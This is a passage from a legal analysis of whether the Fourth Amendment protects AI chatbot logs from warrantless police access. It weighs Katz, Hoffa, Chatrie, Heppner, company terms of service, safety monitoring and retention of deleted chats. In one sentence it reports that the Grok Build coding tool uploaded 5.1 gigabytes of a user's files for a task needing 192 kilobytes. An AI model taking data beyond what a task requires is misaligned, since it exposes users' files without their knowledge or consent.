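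Chat logs are also content, which gives users an argument for protection that they lacked for location data. Before Chatrie, Orin Kerr had argued that courts should protect the contents of online communications and generally leave non-content data, including location, unprotected. The Court rejected his conclusion about location, which Tokson sees as a defeat for Kerr's whole method of reasoning from physical comparisons. A user can still argue for protecting chats under Kerr's approach as well as Kagan's. But Kerr also holds that a letter loses its protection once it reaches the recipient, so a court that followed him would have to decide whether a developer is a recipient in that sense.

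### Rulings on cloud files, searches and chats

A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the court that had split evenly over Chatrie's location data, ruled on stored files on March 10, 2026, three months before the Supreme Court decided Chatrie. In a North Carolina case that began with a tip in 2019, detectives without a warrant had opened files in a man's Google Drive account that nobody had opened before. According to Hoodline's *Cloud Privacy Win, Prison Term Sticks in North Carolina Google Drive Bust* (2026), Judge Stephanie Thacker wrote that Americans have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the files they put in cloud storage. The court still upheld the man's conviction for child pornography because it found the later evidence far enough removed from the unlawful search.

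This ruling gives good support for protecting a document or photograph that a user uploads to a chatbot. It gives less support for protecting the conversation about the document, because a storage service doesn't reply to a file the way a chatbot does. Here again, the defendant won on privacy but still went to prison, for eight years.

State courts in Colorado and Pennsylvania had reached different results on search queries before Chatrie. Chatrie's reasoning weakens the Pennsylvania lead opinion, which denied protection partly because people can go to a library instead of using Google. The government made nearly the same argument in Chatrie, that people can live without Location History, and five justices rejected it. Judges who accept Alito's view of search history could still deny protection by reasoning that a query is a deliberate message to a company. They would then have to explain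 why Kagan's examples of ordinary phone use include sending an email through Gmail, which is also deliberate.

A ruling since Chatrie already fits Tokson's finding about good faith. In United States v. Campbell, decided the day after Chatrie, a federal trial court in New York considered evidence from a tower dump, a practice whose legality Roberts had left open in 2018. The court admitted the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith, noting that they had little case law to consult when they applied for their warrant.

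The gap in the law on AI chats that the Congressional Research Service noted in May 2026 remained after the June ruling in United States v. Kim, the Manhattan securities fraud case. The defense lawyers' association NACDL says Chatrie has implications "well beyond geofence warrants." A defendant whose conversations police obtained without a warrant would now have a much stronger argument than one in 2018, but would still need to persuade a court that talking to a company's AI assistant is one of the ordinary things people do without giving up their privacy.

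## Where does the comparison with a telephone booth hold, and where does it fail?

Chatrie concerned a record of movements, so a defendant whose chats police took without a warrant would still rely on Katz, in which the Court protected a person's words. People get access to a telephone booth and an AI assistant, and keep others out, in much the same way. The comparison is weaker when it comes to who receives the words, because Katz was talking to a man in another city, while a chatbot user is talking to the developer's own computers.

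### Getting in and closing the door

Like the telephone booth, which anyone with a coin could use, ChatGPT is open to almost anyone with an internet connection. This public access does little to help the government's case. In the U.S. Supreme Court's Katz opinions, Justice Stewart compared the caller with a person in a friend's apartment or a taxicab, and Justice Harlan wrote that it did not matter whether the booth was "accessible to the public" at other times.

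A prosecutor might cite Bradley Heppner's case. According to Paul, Weiss' *SDNY court considers whether AI generated documents are subject to privilege protections*, Judge Jed Rakoff reasoned that Heppner had disclosed to a public AI tool what his lawyers told him. But a tool can be public because anyone may sign up, even though other users cannot read what Heppner typed. That kind of openness can matter to attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer, but it should not matter under Katz, because anyone could use the telephone booth too.

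A caller had the booth to himself for a few minutes, and then the next person stepped in. A chatbot serves millions of people at once, but it shows each conversation only to the account that held it, and nobody else takes over the account when the user logs off. The user therefore has a better claim to privacy than Katz did in this respect. The user's claim is weaker on payment, because Katz paid a toll and many people use ChatGPT for free. A prosecutor could argue that they give up their data in exchange, but that argument did not succeed for Location History, which Google also offered for free.

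A password protects a conversation with an AI assistant much as the booth's door protected Katz's call, and encryption shuts out people on the same network more thoroughly than a folding door shut out passers-by. Onlookers could see Katz through the glass but not hear him, whereas a phone displays the words themselves, so an officer who reads a passenger's screen from the next seat on a train has probably not conducted a search. The passenger has exposed only what is on the screen, though, not the rest of his account. The government has a stronger argument that the password does not shut out the developer, whereas the booth door shut out everyone except the man Katz had called.

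Stewart's remark about the "vital role" of the public telephone also applies to AI assistants. Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026), writes that hundreds of millions of people use AI models every day, many have given up traditional search engines for them, and some become strongly attached to them as companions. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) mentions work, therapy and companionship among the uses.

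A prosecutor would point out that Stewart was writing about private communication between people, and that asking a machine for advice is more like consulting a reference book. But many conversations with AI assistants replace ones that people used to have with a friend or a doctor, often by telephone. Even so, a technology's importance does not guarantee protection. The telephone was just as important in 1979, when the Court refused to protect the numbers that Michael Lee Smith dialed.

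### Two routes to a caller's words

Katz was calling men in Miami and Boston, and the telephone company carried his voice to them. The FBI could have asked those men what he said, which would not have been a search. Instead, agents listened in secretly, and the Court held that this was a search.

The company that runs an AI assistant, such as Anthropic with Claude, stores the conversation much as NuVox stored Warshak's emails and also receives it, as the man in Miami received Katz's calls. A court has to decide which role matters more, and the answer depends on why the law does not protect people against those they confide in.

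The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hoffa v. United States* (1966). In the autumn of 1962 James Hoffa, president of the Teamsters union, was on trial in Nashville and living in a hotel suite. Edward Partin, a Baton Rouge union official who had recently been in jail, visited him there regularly. Federal agents had asked Partin to report any attempt to tamper with the jury. According to Partin, Hoffa said he would pay $15,000 or $20,000, "whatever it cost to get to the jury." The trial ended without a verdict, but in 1964 another jury convicted Hoffa of trying to bribe jurors in the first trial. Federal and state prosecutors dropped their charges against Partin or did little to pursue them, and the government paid his wife $1,200.

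Justice Stewart, who wrote the Katz opinion a year later, agreed with Hoffa that the Fourth Amendment protects hotel rooms and spoken words, and that officers can violate it by trickery as well as by force. But Partin had come by invitation, and Hoffa spoke to him or knowingly spoke in front of him. Stewart concluded that Hoffa had relied on his "misplaced confidence that Partin would not reveal his wrongdoing" rather than on the security of the room, and that the Amendment does not protect that kind of trust.

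The decision came before Katz, and a federal appeals court later thought Katz had changed the law on informants who secretly broadcast conversations. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that view in *United States v. White* (1971). Harvey Jackson, a government informant, had worn a hidden radio transmitter during several conversations with James White about drugs. Some took place in Jackson's kitchen, while one agent hid in the closet and another listened outside with a receiver. Prosecutors could not find Jackson for the trial, so the agents testified about what they had heard.

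Justice Byron White, writing for four justices, distinguished Katz because nobody taking part in Katz's calls had revealed them to the government. An informant may write down a conversation afterwards and testify about it without violating the defendant's rights. White reasoned that the informant may therefore also record the conversation or transmit it live, which is likely to be more accurate than the informant's memory. In his view, anyone planning a crime has to accept the risk that a companion is talking to the police, whether or not they suspect it.

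Only four justices signed the opinion in White. Justice Black voted with them because he thought Katz was wrong, and Justice Brennan did so because the events had taken place before Katz. Harlan, who wrote the two-part test, dissented. He objected to reciting the risks people run without "examining the desirability of saddling them upon society," a passage Marshall later quoted in his Smith dissent. But the majority in Smith cited both Hoffa and White as authority for the third-party doctrine, and Alito cited White in his Chatrie dissent for the rule that Katz does not protect face-to-face conversations from the other person. A prosecutor can safely rely on both cases for conversations between people.

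### A listener, a tool or the company itself

A prosecutor seeking to use chat logs would argue that the user chose to confide in Anthropic's system, as Hoffa chose to confide in Partin, so Anthropic is free to repeat what he said. The prosecutor would add that, under White, an accurate recording is no worse for the defendant than a listener's memory, so the log can take the place of a witness. On this argument, the user cannot object that Anthropic acted under an order, because the banks in Miller also produced their records under subpoena and the Court still applied the informant cases to them.

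Applying Hoffa to a chatbot depends on treating the model as a listener. Stewart described the unprotected belief in Hoffa as one about "a person to whom he voluntarily confides his wrongdoing." Justice White wrote of associates who have, for whatever reason, decided to go to the police. A chatbot ordinarily makes no such decision, and usually nobody at the developer knows what the user said. Partin knew Hoffa's secret before he reported it, but the first person to learn a secret from a chat log may well be the detective who requested the log.

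Someone who sees the model as a tool would compare it with a dictating machine or a word processor, which also take in a person's words and process them. Hoffa gives this view some support too, because Stewart wrote that a person who puts something in his filing cabinet or desk drawer has a right to expect that it will be safe from an unreasonable search. A user who asks ChatGPT to tidy up his diary is doing something similar. One objection is that a filing cabinet, unlike ChatGPT, belongs to the person using it and does not answer him.

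Two courts have already described chatbots, though in disputes about other legal protections. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Rakoff of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York also ruled that the work-product doctrine, which shields material prepared for a lawsuit, did not protect Heppner's exchanges with Claude. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman suing for employment discrimination had used ChatGPT to draft her own filings. According to Robo Rhythms' *Federal Courts Just Made Your AI Chats Court Evidence*, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan applied the work-product doctrine and found that the AI was a tool, not a third person.

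A defense lawyer would want to quote Patti, but the finding would help only modestly because it concerns work product. A person can usually show work product to an outsider without losing the protection, unless the outsider is an opponent or likely to pass it to one. Whether OpenAI counts as a third party therefore matters less under that doctrine than under Miller.

The user's privacy claim would be weakest if ChatGPT's replies were treated as OpenAI speaking. OpenAI trained the model, runs it and decides how it should behave, so talking to ChatGPT could count as dealing with OpenAI, just as talking to a bank clerk counts as dealing with the bank.

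Cases about websites both support and weaken the comparison. Pfefferkorn observes that for over twenty years courts have readily treated exchanges between a browser and a website's server as communications, although a computer is at the other end. Courts have also treated search queries and the information people enter in online forms as the contents of a communication. She is interpreting the Stored Communications Act and related statutes, not the Constitution, but her point makes it harder to argue that a prompt is not speech because no person hears it. The same cases can also make the company a party to the exchange. In a 2015 case about advertising cookies under the federal wiretap statute, the Third Circuit held that Google could not have intercepted browser messages if it was their intended recipient.

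Even if the company is speaking, that does not clearly mean its customers have no privacy. Gorsuch asked in Chatrie whether anyone seriously believes that Americans expect no privacy in the records their doctors and pharmacists hold. Doctors answer their patients too, and patients confide in them to get those answers. But Gorsuch was arguing that the third-party doctrine is wrong, and the Court has not abandoned it.

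A judge will probably find it natural to call the assistant a tool when it is correcting a user's letter, but strained when the user is asking it whether to leave his wife. The same log often contains both kinds of conversation, and police cannot know which they will find until they have read it. The Court insisted in Chatrie that whether something is a search cannot depend on what it turns up. This is a good reason to have one rule for the whole log, and to choose the rule that protects its most private contents.

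### Does it matter that a machine received the words?

In Smith, the U.S. Supreme Court called the telephone company's switching equipment "merely the modern counterpart of the operator." By the same reasoning, a court might treat an AI assistant as the counterpart of a clerk, who can repeat what customers tell him. That would weaken the argument that nobody has heard the user's secret.

The defendant in Smith v. Maryland reasonably conceded that he would have had no legitimate expectation of privacy in a number he gave to a live operator, since the operator needed it to connect the call. But Katz protected the conversation even though operators could listen to it, so treating machines like employees does not by itself remove protection from the words that pass through them.

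Treating machines as people hurts a chatbot user more than a telephone caller. If machines count as people, the telephone company's equipment is only someone who might have overheard the call, but the developer's system is the one the user was talking to, so Hoffa applies directly. The user therefore needs a reason to treat machines differently from people, which a caller like Katz never needed.

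In *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* (Iowa Law Review, 2011), Tokson argues that someone whose information reaches only automated systems has lost no privacy that the law should recognize, and so should not lose Fourth Amendment protection either. He observes that internet companies receive data on nearly everything people do online, including their emails and search terms, but that automated equipment generally processes it without any human seeing it. Courts had begun to treat such equipment as equivalent to people without discussing whether they should. Tokson adds survey evidence that internet users distinguish sharply between disclosing something to a person and to a machine.

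The argument fits an ordinary chat well. Most people would feel differently about a question they typed to ChatGPT if they learned that an employee was reading along. The survey evidence matters less, because courts have not traditionally decided what is reasonable by asking people what they expect.

Tokson's automation argument covers only information that stays with machines, and some chats do not. The Star reports that OpenAI's automated systems flagged messages from the person authorities identified as the shooter in a British Columbia attack, and that staff members then investigated. Because of such reviews, which a later section covers, the argument cannot protect every conversation on its own.

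The argument could also hurt the people it is meant to help. If a machine's reading is never a loss of privacy, the government could run its own software over everyone's chats and say that no search took place until an officer opened one of the results. A defender of Tokson's position could reply that users choose to send their words to the developer's machine, not the government's. That is a good reply, but it depends on the user having agreed to one use of his words and not another. Marshall made that argument in his Smith dissent, and a user could rely on it whether a machine or a person had received the words.

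An AI model is also not much like the equipment in Smith. A telephone exchange needed to recognize ten digits or fewer, but Claude has to work out what a message means in order to answer it, and it can draw conclusions that the user never stated. A prosecutor would argue that this makes it more like a human listener, while the user would argue that it makes the log more revealing and so more deserving of protection. Smith does not settle this, because it concerned only a telephone number.

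### Eighteen minutes of sound and years of text

The FBI recorded Katz's words as he spoke them. If the microphone had been off, the agents would have had nothing to collect later. A chat remains on the developer's servers after it ends, and a prosecutor could argue that this puts it outside Katz altogether. Harlan described the booth as private for its "momentary occupants," so a caller who left a list of bets on the shelf would have little basis to object if the police picked it up.

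But a caller gives up control of a booth when he walks away, while a chatbot user keeps control of his account and can return to continue the conversation or delete it. Saving a conversation is also not the same as abandoning it, or no diary would be private. The Star notes that OpenAI offers temporary chats that do not appear in the user's history. Using them shows more clearly that a person wants the conversation to disappear, as a telephone call did. It would be odd, though, if a user who saved his chats under a password had less protection because he saved them.

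Whether police need a warrant for a copy of a conversation can depend more on where it is stored than on what it contains. The FBI took its copies of Heppner's exchanges with Claude, about 31 documents, from his home, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). The agents would have needed a warrant to take any documents from his home. Anthropic may have held the same exchanges on its servers, and no court has decided whether police need a warrant to get them from there.

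The agents in Katz recorded only one end of each call, while a chat log contains both. It would be strange to read a case about eavesdropping as protecting prompts but not answers, although a strict reader could rely on Stewart's reference to the words that the caller "utters into the mouthpiece." Agents who tapped the wire and heard both voices would have intruded on Katz more.

The government's case is slightly stronger because the other speaker is an AI assistant. The agents in Katz took care not to listen to other people, who had their own right to privacy. The assistant has no such right, so reading its answers intrudes only on the user and on any friends or relatives the user has described.

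An AI company can hold far more of a user's conversations than the 18 minutes the FBI had of Katz's, which strengthens the user's claim to privacy. Pfefferkorn points out that the more an assistant can remember, the more useful it becomes and the more comprehensive the company's log of the user's life becomes. The panelists in the Perkins Coie report compared chats with the contents of a mobile phone. In Riley v. California (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even when they have arrested its owner.

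The government can reply that Riley concerned a device in the owner's pocket, and that Miller lost even though investigators had obtained four months of his records. It can also argue from the Court's own reasoning. If 18 minutes and two hours are enough for a search, as Kagan said, then quantity does not determine whether something is a search, and years of chats are no better protected than a minute of them. The user first needs the content of the log to qualify for protection. Its size then becomes a reason to limit what police can take under a warrant.

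FBI agents attached the microphone to Katz's booth themselves, whereas police get a chat log by sending an order to the developer, which retrieves it. The government might argue that this is much less like spying because the company already had the information lawfully. But the U.S. Supreme Court held in Chatrie that it did not matter that a technology company had handed over the data.

A company can sometimes hold the police back, whereas no one could do this for Katz. Justice Jackson wrote in her Chatrie concurrence that the officers first sought further data on all 19 devices and narrowed their list only because Google insisted. But users cannot count on a company to do this. In Katz, the agents' own restraint was no substitute for a judge's approval, so limits that depend on a company's lawyers are not one either.

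### When the user opens the door

Katz would have lost if he had shouted his bets on the sidewalk, since the Fourth Amendment does not protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public." A chatbot user does much the same by posting a share link to a conversation on a public website, and police who open the link have not conducted a search. Someone who sent a link to one friend, not realizing that strangers might find it, could still argue that he did not "knowingly" expose the conversation, but he would probably have to show that his mistake was reasonable.

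Under Hoffa, if a user privately sends a friend the link to a conversation, the friend may pass the conversation to the police, and the user has no constitutional complaint. But the friend cannot give the police the rest of the account.

The Congressional Research Service describes a child exploitation investigation in which a suspect told an undercover agent that he had asked ChatGPT "what would happen if sherlock holmes met q from star trek?" and passed on the reply. The suspect could not object to the agent using what he had said. But investigators still got a warrant before making OpenAI identify the account, because he had disclosed only a few lines, not who he was or what else he had typed.

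An employer's account is less simple, because other people may be able to open it even if only the employee uses it. In Mancusi v. DeForte (1968), state officials took records without a warrant from an office that a union official shared with several colleagues. The Supreme Court held that the union official could still object, because he had to expect colleagues and their guests to come in, but not state officials who had no one's permission.

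By this reasoning, an employee does not lose all protection against the police just because the company's administrators can read his chatbot conversations. But the same reasoning often allows an employer that runs the account to give the police permission to search it. A user who wants to keep a conversation from the police is therefore in a much weaker position on a work account, whatever the courts decide about personal accounts.

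### One confession, five listeners

Suppose a woman has stolen cash from the restaurant where she works. The police suspect her but have no warrant. She has said or written, "I took the money from the safe on Friday." Her Fourth Amendment protection depends on where those words went and how the police got them.

| Where the sentence went | How the police get it | The rule | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
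| Spoken on the telephone in a closed booth | Agents record it from outside | This is a search, under Katz | Settled |
| Told to a bank clerk | The clerk repeats it | This is not a search, under Hoffa | Settled |
| Emailed to a friend | They compel her email provider to hand it over | This is a search, under Warshak | Binding on federal courts in four states, and very likely elsewhere after Chatrie |
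| Typed into a search box | They compel the search company to hand it over | Colorado protects it under its own constitution, and three Pennsylvania justices would not protect it at all | Open under the Fourth Amendment, though Chatrie's reasoning favors protection |
| Typed to an AI assistant | They compel the developer to hand it over | Probably a search, by comparison with email and Chatrie | Open, with no authoritative ruling |

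The table leaves out a second way for the police to learn what she said in the booth or wrote in the email. They need no warrant to ask the man she telephoned or the friend who received the email. She accepted the risk that those people would repeat her words, and the law protected her only against the police obtaining them without those people's help.

The bank clerk and the assistant are the hardest pair to distinguish. Both answer on behalf of a company, and the user told each of them something that neither needed to know. But the clerk heard it and could tell the police even if the bank had no record of it. At the developer, normally nobody could do that without first opening her account and reading the conversation. When the police order the developer to do this, it is much closer to opening her email than to interviewing a witness.

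A judge who accepts that distinction will treat the assistant like the email, while one who thinks that telling a company's system is the same as telling the company will treat it like the clerk. The search box falls in between. A search engine is also the recipient of the sentence, but it usually returns links to what other people have written, so there is less reason to think of it as a confidant, though she would be unlikely to tell it why she needed the money.

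The facts can also move a case from one row to another. If the developer's software flagged her message, and an employee read it and reported it on the company's own initiative, the case would look like the clerk's, at least for the part the employee had read.

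## Do terms of service, safety monitoring and training on chats defeat the expectation of privacy?

People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Grok have usually agreed to terms that let the company scan their conversations, have staff read some of them and, in certain cases, give them to the authorities. A prosecutor who wanted a chat log without a warrant would argue that people who accept such terms cannot reasonably expect privacy. Judge Boggs left room for that argument in Warshak, writing that a provider's stated intention to "audit, inspect, and monitor" its subscribers' emails might end their reasonable expectation of privacy.

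### What users agree to

OpenAI's US consumer policy, last updated on September 10, 2026, lists "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" among the company's ways of preventing fraud, crime and misuse. The policy also lets OpenAI share a user's data with government authorities if the company decides, "in our sole discretion," that someone has broken its terms or the law. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) sets a stricter rule for requests from the authorities, which need valid legal process except in an emergency.

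Anthropic changed its position on training in 2025. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2025), in force from February 19, the company did not train on a conversation unless the user opted in or reported it, or safety systems flagged it. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes the change to training on consumer chats unless the user turns the setting off. Anthropic showed existing users a pop-up and gave them until October 8 to decide, after which they had to choose before they could keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025).

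The current version of Anthropic's terms took effect on July 8, 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that compares successive versions of companies' terms, shows that Anthropic kept the training opt-out but still trains on chats flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out. The disclosure clause now mentions law enforcement. Anthropic may share data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to answer an enforceable government request, prevent serious harm or deal with illegal activity. According to Anthropic's page *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep a flagged chat for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven.

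xAI, the maker of Grok, now operates as SpaceXSI. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on October 27, staff may review conversations to improve product features as well as to investigate misuse. Users grant the company an "irrevocable, perpetual" right to use their content for any purpose, including displaying it in public forums. The same terms leave users the owners of both what they type and what Grok answers, which could help a defendant who relied on Justice Gorsuch's property theory. The government would reply that an owner who has licensed the company to publish his words has not kept much control over them.

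Google gave the most direct warning about human reviewers. In 2025, its notice for the Gemini app asked users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see.

| Company | Training on consumer chats | Who may look | After the user deletes a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (September 2026) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Software monitors content, and some staff may open it | Normally erased within 30 days, later for safety or legal reasons |
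| Anthropic (July 2026) | Yes, unless the user opts out; flagged chats regardless | Software flags chats for safety review | Normally erased within 30 days, but kept up to two years if flagged |
| SpaceXSI (October 2026) | The user's choice when logged in; otherwise yes, where the law permits | Software analyzes content, and staff may review it | Erased within 30 days unless the law requires otherwise |
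| Google (2025) | Yes, unless the user turned off a setting | Reviewers read some chats | Kept up to three years if a reviewer had read it |

Business customers have separate contracts, and OpenAI does not train on their data by default. In *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic promises to delete within 30 days the data that passes through its API, which other companies' software uses to reach Claude. Some customers have negotiated zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic keeps nothing. But Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that Anthropic began keeping data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days, for safety work, despite such agreements with several businesses.

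### Is safety monitoring what Boggs described?

On its wording alone, OpenAI's clause comes close to defeating the expectation of privacy. It applies the word "monitoring" to "any Content," whereas NuVox reserved access only to run and protect its service. A prosecutor would add that OpenAI looks for crimes and sometimes reports them, which is closer to police work than keeping an email server running is.

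Boggs took the phrase from United States v. Simons (2000), in which the Fourth Circuit held that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his internet use at work. His employer, a division of the CIA, had warned its staff that it would audit, inspect and monitor what they did online. The government gave that warning about its own network and then did the monitoring itself. Someone who learns that the government will watch has much less reason to expect privacy from the government than someone who learns that OpenAI will. Boggs applied the phrase to private companies without discussing that difference. He didn't need to, because NuVox had given no such warning, and his remark is not binding for the same reason.

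Boggs's reservation must require more than scanning by software, perhaps employees who routinely read what customers write. Email companies openly scan their customers' messages for spam and viruses, and many also look for known images of child abuse. If that were enough, hardly any email would be private, yet the majority in Chatrie gave emails on Google's servers as an example of things that users reasonably regard as private.

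Human review is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's reviewers see conversations that software has flagged, so most users' chats never reach them, and Boggs's comparison with hotel maids still works reasonably well. Google went further in its 2025 notice, warning all users that a person might read what they wrote and advising them to leave out anything confidential. If any developer's terms meet the Warshak description, Google's probably do. Even so, the notice was about reviewers working for Google. A user who accepted that a stranger might check the quality of an answer had not accepted that a detective could read the whole account.

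### How courts read the small print

In Byrd v. United States (2018), a woman rented a car and gave the keys to Terrence Byrd, whom the rental agreement did not list as a driver. Pennsylvania state troopers stopped him, noticed that he was not listed, and told him they did not need his consent to search the car. They found body armor and 49 bricks of heroin in the trunk. The government argued that an unlisted driver could never expect privacy in a rental car, and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule. Justice Kennedy pointed out that rental agreements also forbid driving on unpaved roads or while holding a phone, and that a driver who breaks those terms plainly keeps his expectation of privacy. Such terms divide risk between the company and its customer, and have little to do with whether the driver can expect privacy from the police.

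Byrd helps a chatbot user only up to a point. The term broken in that case limited who could drive a rental car, whereas a developer's terms cover who may look at a user's chats. A warning about monitoring clearly bears more on privacy than a rental company's ban on driving on dirt roads.

Some courts have decided cases on the basis of such warnings. In United States v. Stratton (2017), a man had used Sony's PlayStation network to download child pornography. Sony's terms allowed it to monitor activity on the network and pass evidence of crimes to the police. A federal trial court in Kansas held that these terms had ended his reasonable expectation of privacy.

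The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, reached the opposite conclusion in United States v. Maher (2024). Google's software had matched a file in Ryan Maher's account with a known image of child sexual abuse, and Google reported the file although none of its employees had opened it. A police investigator then opened it without a warrant. The government argued, among other things, that Google's terms had warned Maher that the company might review his content. The court held that this warning did not eliminate his expectation of privacy against the government, though it upheld his conviction under the good-faith exception. OpenAI says that it does monitor content, not just that it might, so a prosecutor could argue that the Maher ruling doesn't apply. That argument would be weak, because Google's software had in fact scanned Maher's files.

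In *Terms of Service and Fourth Amendment Rights* (2024), Orin Kerr argues that courts are mistaken to treat terms of service as a surrender of rights. Because the Fourth Amendment limits the government, he argues, a contract between a user and a company governs only what the company may do with an account, not what the police may do. Older cases about physical places support him. In Stoner v. California (1964), the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not let officers into a guest's room, even though guests agree to let staff in to clean and make repairs.

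Kerr's argument is strongest when the company resembles a landlord or a carrier. It doesn't resolve the problem of Miller, where the bank's right to see the checks mattered regardless of its terms. A judge who thinks the developer is simply the recipient of a prompt could accept Kerr's whole argument and still rule for the government.

If companies' terms decided whether chats were protected, the Fourth Amendment would also become the "crazy quilt" that Justice Blackmun wanted to avoid in Smith v. Maryland (1979). His reasoning favored the government in that case, but it favors the user here. If training terms controlled Fourth Amendment rights, millions of Claude users might have lost protection in October 2025, when Anthropic changed its default training setting. Two people asking Grok the same question would have different rights if only one had logged in.

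Ordinary readers also don't weigh the wording of terms as judges do. In an experiment published in 2016, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler gave a national sample of Americans either vague or explicit wording about practices such as automated analysis of emails. The two groups were about equally likely to think they had agreed to the practice. The experiment was about what companies may do, so it doesn't show what users expect from the police. But the result makes it hard to believe that people's expectations depend on whether a company wrote "may review" or "will monitor."

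### Does training on chats make a difference?

Training on chats gives the prosecutor an argument that monitoring doesn't. A company that improves a commercial product with customers' chats is plainly using them for its own business, and Boggs distinguished Miller's bank from NuVox partly on the basis of such business use.

Training on chats can't defeat the expectation of privacy by itself, because the Court found a search in Chatrie despite Google's use of location data for advertising. Training also exposes a conversation less than Miller's checks were exposed to bank tellers. Software adjusts the model slightly in response to vast quantities of text, and nobody has to read any particular chat. Anthropic keeps the chats it uses for training in de-identified form for up to five years, but under its February 2025 policy it could link a flagged conversation back to its author if it needed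 to enforce its rules.

A user's claim to privacy is harder to defend if he knowingly agreed to training. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up was more direct than Google's prompt in Chatrie. It asked users whether Anthropic could use their chats to improve Claude, and they had to answer to keep using it, so a court would have more reason to hold them to their choice. But treating a yes as permission for the police to read the chats would give it a meaning that the pop-up never suggested.

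If training on chats defeated the expectation of privacy, rights would also be distributed oddly. Employees using company accounts, which are excluded from training by default, would keep their protection, while a student with a free account would lose it unless they changed a setting.

Sometimes the user has not chosen to send the data. Axios describes a test of Grok Build in which the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a coding task that needed 192 kilobytes. After the discovery, Elon Musk promised in July 2026 to delete all the user data the company had received up to then. Even if the terms permitted the upload, a programmer can hardly have "knowingly exposed" files that he did not know were leaving his computer.

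### The ruling in Heppner

Judge Rakoff's decision in United States v. Heppner is the one prosecutors are most likely to quote on an AI company's privacy terms. In October 2025 a grand jury charged Heppner with cheating investors in GWG Holdings out of more than $150 million. Before he was charged, but after he had received a subpoena and learned that he was a target, he used Claude to write reports about his possible defenses. He drew partly on what his lawyers had told him and later shared the reports with them, but they had not asked him to write them. After the FBI seized the reports, prosecutors agreed not to read them until the court ruled on whether they were privileged.

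Rakoff ruled for the government on February 10, 2026, and gave his reasons a week later in an opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. Claude is not a lawyer, and he wrote that this "alone disposes" of the claim to attorney-client privilege. He found it a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, like an expert they had hired. But he had acted on his own, and Claude tells users that it cannot give formal legal advice.

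Rakoff relied on Anthropic's February 2025 policy to decide the question of confidentiality. He noted that Anthropic collects prompts and answers, uses them to train Claude, and may disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities." He concluded that Heppner could have had no "reasonable expectation of confidentiality in his communications." He added in a footnote that even if some of what Heppner typed had been privileged, he gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have by telling any other outsider.

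Rakoff read the policy too broadly on training. The version he cited allowed training only on chats that users had opted in or reported, or that Anthropic's systems had flagged, and he made no finding that any of these exceptions applied to Heppner. The disclosure clause does support him, since Anthropic reserved the right to give data to regulators who asked for it and to others in connection with litigation.

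Lawyers disagree about Rakoff's ruling. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that he treated the policy as decisive. Courts already accept that a law firm can store privileged documents with a cloud company without losing the privilege, if the company takes reasonable steps to keep them confidential. NDNY-FCBA, the federal court bar association in northern New York, published a defense of the ruling that treats the AI tool as a participant in the conversation.

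### Confidentiality is not the same as privacy

Privilege can keep evidence from the government even when it has a warrant, so judges construe it narrowly. The Fourth Amendment usually requires only that the police get a warrant first. For example, no privilege covers a burglar's letter confessing to his brother, but the police still need a warrant to open it in the mail. In Heppner's case the agents had a warrant, and his lawyers did not challenge it, so Rakoff had no Fourth Amendment question to decide.

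The two rules also treat disclosure differently. A client who tells an outsider what his lawyer advised normally loses the privilege against everyone, but Katz kept his Fourth Amendment protection against the FBI even though he had told a man in Miami about his bets.

A prosecutor could still argue that Heppner weakens the user's position, because both rules depend on what it is reasonable to expect. If Anthropic's policy makes it unreasonable to expect a chat to stay confidential, it is hard to see how a user could reasonably expect the government not to obtain it. Rakoff also wrote more generally that AI users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to a platform that keeps them in the ordinary course of business. That sentence is close to a summary of Miller and could appear in a Fourth Amendment opinion with little change.

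Heppner gives real support to the argument that a company's terms defeat the expectation of privacy, but three things count against that argument. First, the court could reject the privilege claim because Claude is not a lawyer, so it did not need the passage on confidentiality. Second, federal trial judges in Manhattan must follow Maher, under which a warning that the company may look at a user's content does not end the user's privacy against the police. Rakoff had no reason to mention Maher in a case about privilege. Third, four months after Heppner, the Supreme Court found a search in Chatrie even though Google had warned users that it might share their location data with law enforcement.

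### Chats that users have deleted

Deleting a conversation is about the clearest sign a user can give that he wants nobody else to see it, but deletion does not always destroy the conversation. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. She was supervising the evidence in a copyright suit against the company by The New York Times and others, and the publishers wanted to search the logs for answers that reproduced their articles. OpenAI fought the order and told users that it covered consumer ChatGPT and API content from then on, so chats that people deleted stayed in storage.

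In October 2025, Wang ended the general duty to keep new logs, effective late September, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved. The publishers also wanted to examine a sample, and in November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. He reasoned that ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose calls the government had secretly wiretapped.

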